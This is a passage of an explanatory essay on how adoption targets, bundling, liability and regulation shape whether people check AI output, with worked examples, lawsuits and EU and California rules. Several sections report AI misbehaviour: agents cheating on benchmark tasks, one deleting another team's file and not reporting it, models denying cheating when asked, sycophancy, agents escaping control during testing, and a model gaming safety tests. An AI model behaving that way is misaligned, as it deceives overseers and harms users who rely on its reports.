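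Amazon now measures "normalized deployments", which count AI-assisted code that reaches production. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, and code usually has to pass some tests before release, but it would still count code that fails a month later. Amazon's newer guidelines for engineers make AI central to software development without making usage the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. However, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that AI metrics still matter at the company. The reported changes concern the leaderboard and the guidelines, and don't establish that Amazon has dropped its 80% target.

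### Bundles and features switched on by default

A vendor can also increase adoption without persuading anyone to choose its AI product. It can add AI to software people already use, switch it on, and include it in the price. People can then start using AI without any effort, but may have to take several extra steps to avoid it.

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Subscribers could keep their old features at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. But according to the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, Microsoft's two emails and blog post about the change did not mention that plan. Subscribers found it only after selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

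The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers and deliberately hidden the Classic plan to keep more of them on more expensive plans. If all of these customers had renewed at the higher prices, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds about a week after the ACCC sued.

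Microsoft has since filed a defence. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis published in July by the law firm Maddocks, Microsoft accepts that the emails and the blog post left out the Classic plan. But it argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, and that Classic was a temporary offer to retain people who were about to leave. It also points to a January 2025 blog post that did mention the plan. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because the emails appeared to set out customers' choices but omitted a cheaper one. The court had not ruled when the analysis was published.

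Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar consumer investigation on 27 July 2026 and had made no finding at that stage (CMA case page, *Microsoft*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May explains that Microsoft first gave existing subscribers Copilot at no extra cost, then moved them by default to a higher-priced plan at renewal.

Both consumer cases concern home subscriptions and what customers knew about prices, not whether they checked Copilot's answers. A separate British investigation covers workplaces, where Microsoft's business software has more than 20 million users. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) examines whether bundles, default settings and AI features already switched on limit customers' choice. The CMA acknowledges that bundles can bring convenience and discounts, but it also raises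 the possibility that AI features which learn from use become harder to leave over time.

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, letting the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Any rules would aim to protect competition, so they might give employers a better choice of assistants without making staff check them more carefully.

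### What a count of use leaves out

The figures from the bookkeeper example show why a manager who watches usage may prefer the wrong behaviour.

| Illustrative month | She checks every total | She checks none |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | 86 | 92 |
| Time spent on checks | $860 | $0 |
| Losses from errors | $344 | $1,840 |
| Net benefit to the firm | $3,698 | $3,128 |

At the end of the month, her manager can see the first two rows. When she skips the checks, she delegates more work and spends less time on it. The extra errors cost more than the time she saves, but that loss may appear months later, in a dispute with a supplier and in another department's budget. If the firm set a target of 90 delegated tasks, she would meet it by skipping the checks, but if she kept checking, she would have to delegate four tasks that were not worth delegating.

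Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides her effort between work the employer can measure and work it can't, and on a fixed salary she is willing to do some of both. Here, the measured work is using AI and the unmeasured work is checking. A bonus for use makes her use AI more, but she may take some of the extra effort from checking. If the employer measures use exactly, the best bonus for one more unit of effort spent on it is

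b = U − d × V,

where U is what that unit is worth to the employer, V is what a unit of checking is worth, and d is how much checking the extra use displaces.

Suppose one more minute of AI use is worth $2 to the firm and a minute of checking is worth $1.60. If each extra minute of use displaces half a minute of checking, the best bonus is $1.20 per minute of use. If it displaces a full minute, the best bonus is 40 cents. If the minute of use is worth $1.50 and displaces a full minute of checking, the best bonus is −10 cents, so the firm should slightly discourage extra use. The best bonus is also closer to zero when the measure of use is noisy and the employee dislikes unpredictable pay.

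Under the formula, rewarding use can also make sense. If the product makes checking easier, for example by linking each total to its invoice lines, more use may lead to more checking, in which case d is negative and the best bonus is higher than U. Holmström and Milgrom also found that employers can do better by separating work that is easy to measure from work that is hard to measure. The firm could judge one person on how many accounts she settles, and have someone whose pay doesn't depend on that number check those accounts.

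Amazon did not formally pay employees for using tokens, so the model does not fit its leaderboard exactly. But an employee who believes her manager is watching her token use has much the same reason to raise it as one who is paid for it.

### How often workers check

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI.

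The 66% figure can include workers who only once accepted an AI answer without checking it, even if it was an email greeting that didn't need checking. It therefore doesn't show that two thirds of AI answers go unchecked. The 56% figure is more worrying, although it covers minor mistakes as well as serious ones and includes only those that people noticed.

A smaller survey gives more detail about why people skip checks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, which included setting goals and adapting the output as well as checking it, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The results are correlations based on what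 people remembered, so they don't show that confidence in AI caused anyone to think less.

One reason they gave was lack of time. One salesperson said they could lose their job for missing a daily quota, so they used AI to save time and had little opportunity to think about the result. The quota was for sales rather than AI use, but it had the effect Holmström and Milgrom predict. An employer can discourage checking without setting any AI target, by raising its output targets to match the time it expects AI to save.

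Deloitte Australia's report for the country's employment department shows how errors can surface outside the organisation that made them. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automates penalties for jobseekers, and published it in 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version, published that October, disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

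Deloitte did not say that the model had produced the errors, and the department said that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. There is no evidence that an adoption target played any part, but a count of AI use at Deloitte would have recorded the drafting as a success. An outside expert knew the subject well enough to recognise sources that could not be real, and so found the errors that neither the firm nor its client had caught before publication.

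### When colleagues stop checking

People at work also take cues from each other. If everyone in the accounts office pays the assistant's totals without opening an invoice, a new bookkeeper may conclude that checking is unnecessary or would make her look slow. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, published in August 2026, simulates how this reliance on AI could spread.

The simulation has a network of 400 people, who decide in each of 100 rounds whether to use the AI and whether to check its answers. Each person has a belief about how good the AI is, based on their own results and on what they learn from their neighbours. They can also copy their neighbours' behaviour, so the more neighbours accepted AI answers unchecked in the last round, the more attractive it becomes to do the same, whether or not those answers were right.

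The parameter s measures the strength of this pull. If s = 0.3 and all of a person's neighbours skip checks, she finds unchecked use as attractive as if her estimate of the AI's average score had risen by 0.3, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1. This happens even though she has learned nothing about the AI, and checking becomes no more attractive to her.

In the simulation, with a weak AI and hard tasks, people checked the AI on 29% of tasks when there was no such pull. At s = 0.6, they checked it on 0.2%, and the overreliance score rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Swapping experiences made people's beliefs more alike, but average overreliance rose only when people could copy unchecked use. Checking declined smoothly as the pull grew, so a real organisation might not notice the decline.

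The table compares three remedies at s = 0.3. The last column is the average loss compared with the best available choice.

| Simulated workplace | Tasks on which people checked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use is visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| The pull of unchecked use is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Checking is also visible, with a strong pull | 100% | 0.07 |

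In a simulation with a weak AI and hard tasks, making checking visible reversed the spread of unchecked use, because each person who checked made checking more attractive to her neighbours. But the test set the influence of visible checking at 1.0, more than three times that of unchecked use. With a weaker influence, the recovery was only partial. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that making checking visible is generally better than making it easier. In a separate test of the simulation under the same conditions, the effort required to check affected overreliance more than any other factor.

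The simulation's numbers have not been fitted to data, and nobody has measured how strongly real employees copy each other's checking, so the percentages are not predictions. Real colleagues may not see what others do. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of employees who used AI said they had hidden it and presented its work as their own. Still, the simulation identifies a risk that an employer could look for. A leaderboard lets everyone see who uses AI most but not who checks its output, and that kind of visibility made checking collapse in the simulation.

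An employer could test this by having some teams show their checks, for example by recording in a shared file which invoices they compared, while other teams work as usual. It could then audit a sample of finished work from both groups.

### The case for a target

Employers have a legitimate reason to encourage AI use. Staff may avoid a useful tool because they distrust it, dislike changing their habits or fear looking replaceable. Fortune's May article includes the argument that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues underused even a system they could see was good. If a bookkeeper refuses to try a good AI assistant, the firm gets none of the benefit, and usage figures would at least show that the assistant isn't being used.

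People also need practice to learn what to delegate, how to describe a task and where a product tends to fail. For example, they have to try an assistant on credit notes to find out that it misreads them. Amazon and Meta hoped that tracking use would encourage employees to find new applications.

But people may not get better at checking AI output as they use it more. Some of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues became less careful over time, and the consultants who were given an introduction to GPT-4 were less accurate than those who used it without one. People are more likely to learn about a product's errors through practice if they find out which of its answers were wrong.

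A target is therefore easiest to defend when it is temporary and requires people to learn something. The building firm could ask each employee to try the assistant on ten old invoices whose correct totals it knows, and to record the mistakes. That would give reluctant staff a reason to start and everyone a better estimate of the error rate. Once people know how to use the assistant, an ongoing target adds less to their skill and still penalises anyone who rightly does a task by hand. Replacing it with a target for the number of checks would not solve the problem, because people could tick a box without opening the invoice.

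## Reputation, liability and regulation

An employer can drop a bad target, but the vendor still decides how its product sounds, when the product asks for permission and which version to release. The vendor in the bookkeeper example would stop gaining from her misplaced trust if it had to cover 0.2% of the losses from errors. Customers can impose that cost by leaving, courts by awarding damages, and regulators by restricting what a vendor may sell. All three are more likely to act when someone notices the harm.

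### What a vendor loses when customers find out

A business can try several models on its own files and move its spending to the one that does best. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains why the threat of losing customers can keep a seller honest even if no court would punish cheating. A seller that cheats makes a quick gain but loses future profit from customers who find out, so honesty is more profitable if that future profit exceeds the gain.

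In the bookkeeper's case, a small risk of discovery would be enough to remove the vendor's gain from misleading her. Under a usage fee, the vendor earned $43 a month when she knew the true error rate and $46 when she underestimated it. If 10% of customers leave each month, the average customer stays ten months, so an informed customer is worth $430 and a misled one $460. But if discovering the truth raises the monthly cancellation rate among misled customers to 10.7%, they are also worth only about $430 each.

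However, customers who check find more errors. The informed bookkeeper catches about 3.4 errors a month. The misled one doesn't check, and she finds about 0.9 if she happens to notice one wrong total in five. If each error found adds one percentage point to the monthly chance of cancelling, the informed customer is worth $320 to the vendor and the misled one $421. This probably exaggerates the problem, because an informed user expects about four errors a month and may not hold them against the vendor. Still, a vendor that looked only at cancellations could conclude that checking hurts its business.

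### Public comparisons

Published tests let buyers compare products without finding the errors themselves. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate, at 62.8%.

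The test has 25 scenarios. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion, so the person who set the task would have seen only that there was more space.

Asking an AI agent whether it cheated may not give a buyer a reliable answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. A buyer would therefore need to inspect what the agent did or rely on someone who has.

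Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own interests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model, scored 17.0% on the sycophancy test and 30.7% on the dark patterns test. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a further benchmark that measures whether models write more tokens than necessary. These tests are directly relevant to commercial incentives because flattery can bring users back more often and extra tokens increase usage-based bills.

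Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents a building firm from checking whether the scenarios involve invoices like its own. The benchmarks measure only how models behave, not whether users notice problems with that behavior.

The tracker is too new to have changed a product. The best evidence that reputation can change one is still OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, though complaints led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery.

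### How a claim against a vendor works

Liability can reach a vendor that has kept its customers. In the United States, an injured person can sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand reduced the test to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

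B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose software that detects a crisis during a long conversation would cost a vendor $5 million a year and prevent two deaths a year on average, and a court valued each death at $10 million. The software would prevent $20 million of harm, so a vendor that left it out would be negligent.

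Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. A design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family suing OpenAI in *Raine* makes this argument. In many states, a design can also be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was practical. A vendor can also be liable for failure to warn if it knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise.

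The type of legal claim that succeeds against a vendor affects what the vendor changes. A vendor can guard against a failure-to-warn claim by putting a one-sentence warning under every answer, although experiments have found that general warnings are the weakest way to reduce overreliance. In a design claim, a court judges the product's behaviour, including flattery, memory and default settings, so the vendor has to change that behaviour or risk paying damages.

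Neither claim would help the bookkeeper's firm much. US courts generally do not let a business use product liability to recover purely financial losses, so a firm that overpaid a supplier would have to rely on its contract with the AI vendor. Unchecked office work most often causes losses of this kind, which product liability covers least.

### The suits over users' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones in January 2026, so no appeals court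 reviewed that distinction.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

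On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases to be handled together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026); National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). These rulings let families pursue their claims but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any death. That question is still before the San Francisco court (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

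Most of these cases concern emotional dependence and suicide, but one is closer to ordinary overreliance. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They describe this as practising medicine without a licence. If a court agreed, vendors would have a strong reason to block some kinds of advice rather than just add a disclaimer.

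### Did the suits change the products?

OpenAI published a post on planned improvements to its safeguards the day the Raines sued, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, the main attraction of its product. The incentive to increase adoption would not have led it to give up some use for safety.

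Both companies faced pressure from more than the lawsuits. Character.AI's announcement referred to news reports and questions from regulators, and OpenAI was already working on its response to people in distress. The fear of damages is hard to separate from the fear of bad publicity, because a lawsuit creates both. Just two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI's staff received the "Code Orange" message, which called for more daily users.

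Damages will deter a vendor only if enough injured people sue and win. Suppose making a model more agreeable earned a vendor an extra $100 million each year and caused 20 serious injuries, each of which a court would value at $10 million. The harm would be $200 million, twice the gain. But if only one in ten injured people sued successfully, the vendor would pay $20 million and still gain $80 million. The change would lose money only if the vendor had to pay for more than half of the injuries. Courts can add punitive damages to make up for claims that nobody brings, but usually only when a defendant has behaved especially badly.

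Large claims also do little to deter a company that can't pay them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care. Futurism reported that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. The winning bid for its platform in December was just over $32 million, still subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but anyone who sued such a company late might find little left to collect. OpenAI has much more to lose from large claims than a company in that position.

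### Suits by states

A state can sue without waiting for injured users to come forward. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state's ten claims include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

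For errors that users never notice, such penalties could matter more than damages, because a state generally does not have to prove that each deceived customer was injured. At the maximum rate, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion. The penalty could therefore be trivial or enormous, depending on whether a court counts violations by user, by advertisement or in some other way.

Eight more states sued on 14 October, in separate but coordinated cases that share large passages of text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the allegations resemble those Meta settled with states in August over its social media products. Claims developed against companies that earn money from attention may therefore shape how courts treat chatbots.

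California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. The case arose from an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

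Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Both could be right, because a problem shared by all vendors can still be worse at one that tests too quickly. But the suit concerns agents that escaped control, so a victory for California would not establish that a product was unsafe because its users had stopped checking.

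Even an unsuccessful lawsuit may reveal how a vendor makes decisions. Each side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, which could include A/B test results, release memos and growth targets. The public may see little of this if a court seals the documents or the parties settle early, as they did in the Character.AI cases.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and that its maker is liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. A substantial update can count as a new product, and vendors replace their models often, so the directive should cover popular assistants fairly quickly.

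The directive also makes claims easier to win. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult. A vendor cannot escape liability through its terms of use.

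The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. The bookkeeper's firm would therefore get nothing for an overpayment under the new European rules either.

It is also unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. Under the directive's preamble, software is a product but information is not. In *VI v KRONE*, a 2021 case under the older rules, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that its chatbot is like the newspaper. The injured user could reply that the software generated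 the advice specifically for her, and that the fault lies in the software. Until a court decides, vendors face more legal risk from an agent that deletes someone's photographs than from an assistant that gives bad diet advice.

### What insurers' exclusions do

Insurance can spread the cost of accidents without removing the incentive to prevent them, as long as careful customers pay less. An insurer might charge a hospital less if its staff checked AI summaries against patients' records, and charge a vendor less if it tested each release. If everyone pays the same premium, an insured company gains little from extra care.

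Many insurers would rather not cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. Insurers have little data on past losses to help them set prices. They also fear that one faulty update could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

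The effect of an AI exclusion depends on whose insurance policy contains it. If it is in the building firm's policy, the firm bears the cost when a wrong calculation injures someone, so it has more reason to check calculations or ask the vendor to accept the liability. A large vendor without cover also bears the full cost of claims against it. But a small vendor with few assets may take the risk, because bankruptcy would limit its losses. Exclusions can also leave victims without compensation, even when they make the insured company more careful.

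Some insurers have started to sell specific cover for AI errors instead. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. This could encourage a vendor to measure its error rate honestly, because an inflated accuracy figure would make a later fall in accuracy easier to prove. The policy would not help if neither the vendor nor the customer noticed the fall.

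### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulation can require a safeguard before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily. The customer organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

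The Act also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. This could bring users' estimates of its error rate closer to the true rate.

The EU has postponed these rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, how carefully a recruiter must check an AI system's ranking of candidates depends on the customer's own policies and other laws.

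Even after those dates, the Act will not set a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider might try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with a training video and an on-screen reminder, even if neither helped people catch errors. A stronger rule would require the provider or customer to test overseers with planted errors. An ordinary assistant that adds up invoices is not high-risk, so neither the current requirement nor the stronger rule would protect the bookkeeper.

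One part of the Act, in force since February 2025, applies more widely. It bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In principle this could cover a chatbot that manipulated vulnerable users to keep them talking. But a regulator would have to show both manipulation and sufficiently serious harm. A model that became slightly more flattering because users preferred it would probably fall outside the ban.

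### California and the White House accord

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must by default give a reminder every three hours that it is not human and that the child should take a break. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

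The break reminder is a rare case of a law that adds friction to a conversational product. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The law therefore requires operators to show children a reminder after three hours, but still allows them to design their products to encourage longer sessions.

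SB 53, another California law, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It does not address dangers such as an assistant making thousands of small accounting errors.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These promises follow from the White House accord of 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors could start work before the standards are ready. Whether anyone examines a company's targets for daily users will depend on what those standards cover and how much access the auditors get.

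| Rule | Engagement metrics | Product defaults |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Not covered | Covered in high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Only if the resulting product is manipulative and seriously harmful | The same |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Not covered, but may be evidence in a case | Only through damages for a defect |
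| California's SB 243 | Not covered | Crisis procedure for companion chatbots and break reminders for children |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered, except as part of a plan for catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Depends on the audit standards | Depends on the audit standards |

Under these rules, a vendor can still choose a model because users return to it more often. The rules restrict some of the products that might result, mostly where the harm is severe or the user is a child.

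### Proposals to disclose what vendors optimise for

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions regulators could ask vendors. One is whether a company has run A/B tests of more and less sycophantic versions to measure their effect on growth, retention or paid subscriptions. Another is whether executives' pay depends on figures such as daily messages per active user. The answers would show whether a vendor knew it would lose users by releasing a safer version, and how it responded.

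In later recommendations, Georgetown Law (2025) calls for companies to separate revenue targets from decisions about model safety, name the people who approve each release, and publish sycophancy test results before the release. It also calls for independent auditors, ideally from government agencies, to test the models. Its three contributors, all former US consumer-protection officials, expect few firms to do this voluntarily because it may conflict with how they make money.

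Separating revenue from safety may be difficult, because a vendor that ignored how often users return could release a safe model that nobody wanted. A more practical rule would let the vendor use the return rate but require it to publish that rate and the sycophancy test result together for each major release. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the return rate would have been up and the sycophancy result would have been missing, and that omission alone would have given outsiders a reason to ask questions.

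Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance once and does not mention the loss of workers' skills. He proposes a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone other than investors. It would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Vendors often don't know how their customers check this work, so customer organisations would have to supply some of the information.

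Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warns investors that its own statements about AI risks could be used against it in court. Voluntary disclosure would therefore put the most open vendor at a disadvantage, both in litigation and against rivals that publish less. Requiring every large vendor to answer the same questions would reduce that disadvantage.

### Who should do the testing

Vendors that report on their own safety can choose tests that make them look good. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that both the EU AI Act and SB 53 depend mainly on companies assessing themselves, including deciding what counts as harmful behaviour. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, also describes how social media companies withdrew access they had given researchers. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta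 closed its CrowdTangle monitoring tool in 2024. Companies would find it harder to withdraw access if researchers had a legal right to it.

Chatbots are harder to study from outside than social media because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Auditors can measure how a model responds to test questions, but they need real conversations to learn how often harm occurs. The most common severe problem that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations appeared in about one in 1,300. An auditor would need a random sample of roughly 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and hundreds of thousands to compare several versions of a model reliably. Access to those conversations would require strong privacy protection, such as software that counts cases without showing anyone the text.

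Belli offers European food law as a template. The law defines safe food, businesses are responsible for what they sell, and public authorities take samples. The comparison supports independent sampling, but it works less well for sycophancy, because a laboratory can measure the amount of a toxin in peanut butter, while reasonable people disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery. Regulators could start with cases that are easier to judge, such as a model that changes a correct sum because the user objects.

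### Would stricter rules backfire?

A vendor that is penalized for harmful answers but not for withholding useful ones has a reason to warn and refuse too often. It might add a disclaimer to every total it calculates, or refuse medical questions that it could answer well. Users would then learn to ignore the warnings or would go without help they needed.

Medical disclaimers had almost vanished from models' answers before the recent wave of lawsuits, so there was little sign that fear of liability was making vendors too cautious. That could change if families start to win large awards. Regulators can reduce the risk of excessive caution by counting the right answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

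Audits also cost small vendors more per user. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would cost 0.02 cents per user for a vendor with a billion users and $20 per user for one with 10,000. Large vendors might welcome a rule that kept out rivals. SB 53 limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and an audit rule could use a similar threshold. But that could exempt some risky products, since a small companion app for teenagers could do more harm per user than a large coding tool. Small vendors of such products could take a cheaper, shared test instead of a full audit.

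Vendors can also game a published measure. A model could learn to disagree politely on a standard set of prompts and flatter users the rest of the time, much as the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues targeted a few users without scoring worse on a standard test. Private questions that change over time, like Gray Swan's, make this harder, as does checking test results against a sample of real conversations. An auditor could also use the vendor's A/B results to compare the version the vendor released with those it rejected. Training the model to pass a test would not easily hide a pattern of choosing versions with higher return rates and worse safety scores.

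## Buying and contracting for checked use

Few AI rules cover the bookkeeper's invoices, and product liability will not repay her firm for an overpayment, so the firm has to protect itself through its contract. It has the most influence before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale, and it can negotiate again at renewal.

The US government publishes its terms for buying AI, which show what a very large customer can obtain. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued the two main memoranda in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, added a detailed contract clause for language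 models that took effect on 19 October 2026.

### Specifying the work and paying for checks

A buyer that asks for "an accurate assistant" has no way to reject a poor one. The building firm could instead ask that the assistant get fewer than 2% of totals wrong on the firm's own invoices, that every figure link to the invoice line it came from, and that a comparison take no more than $5 of a bookkeeper's time. In M-25-22, OMB strongly encourages agencies to define their needs by results in this way. It also tells them to seek demonstrations that closely resemble real working conditions.

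The specification should include a budget for checking. The bookkeeper's checks cost $860 a month, about 34 times the $25 price of her seat. A firm that budgets only for the seat is in effect assuming that nobody will check. Links that halved the cost of each comparison would save $430 a month, so the firm could pay several times the current seat price for a product with good links and still save money.

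Public bodies face the same expense with less room in their budgets. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Such an agency can buy a product whose work costs less to check, or hand over fewer tasks. Otherwise it accepts the error rate of unchecked work, and it should at least find out what that rate is.

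### What vendors disclose when asked

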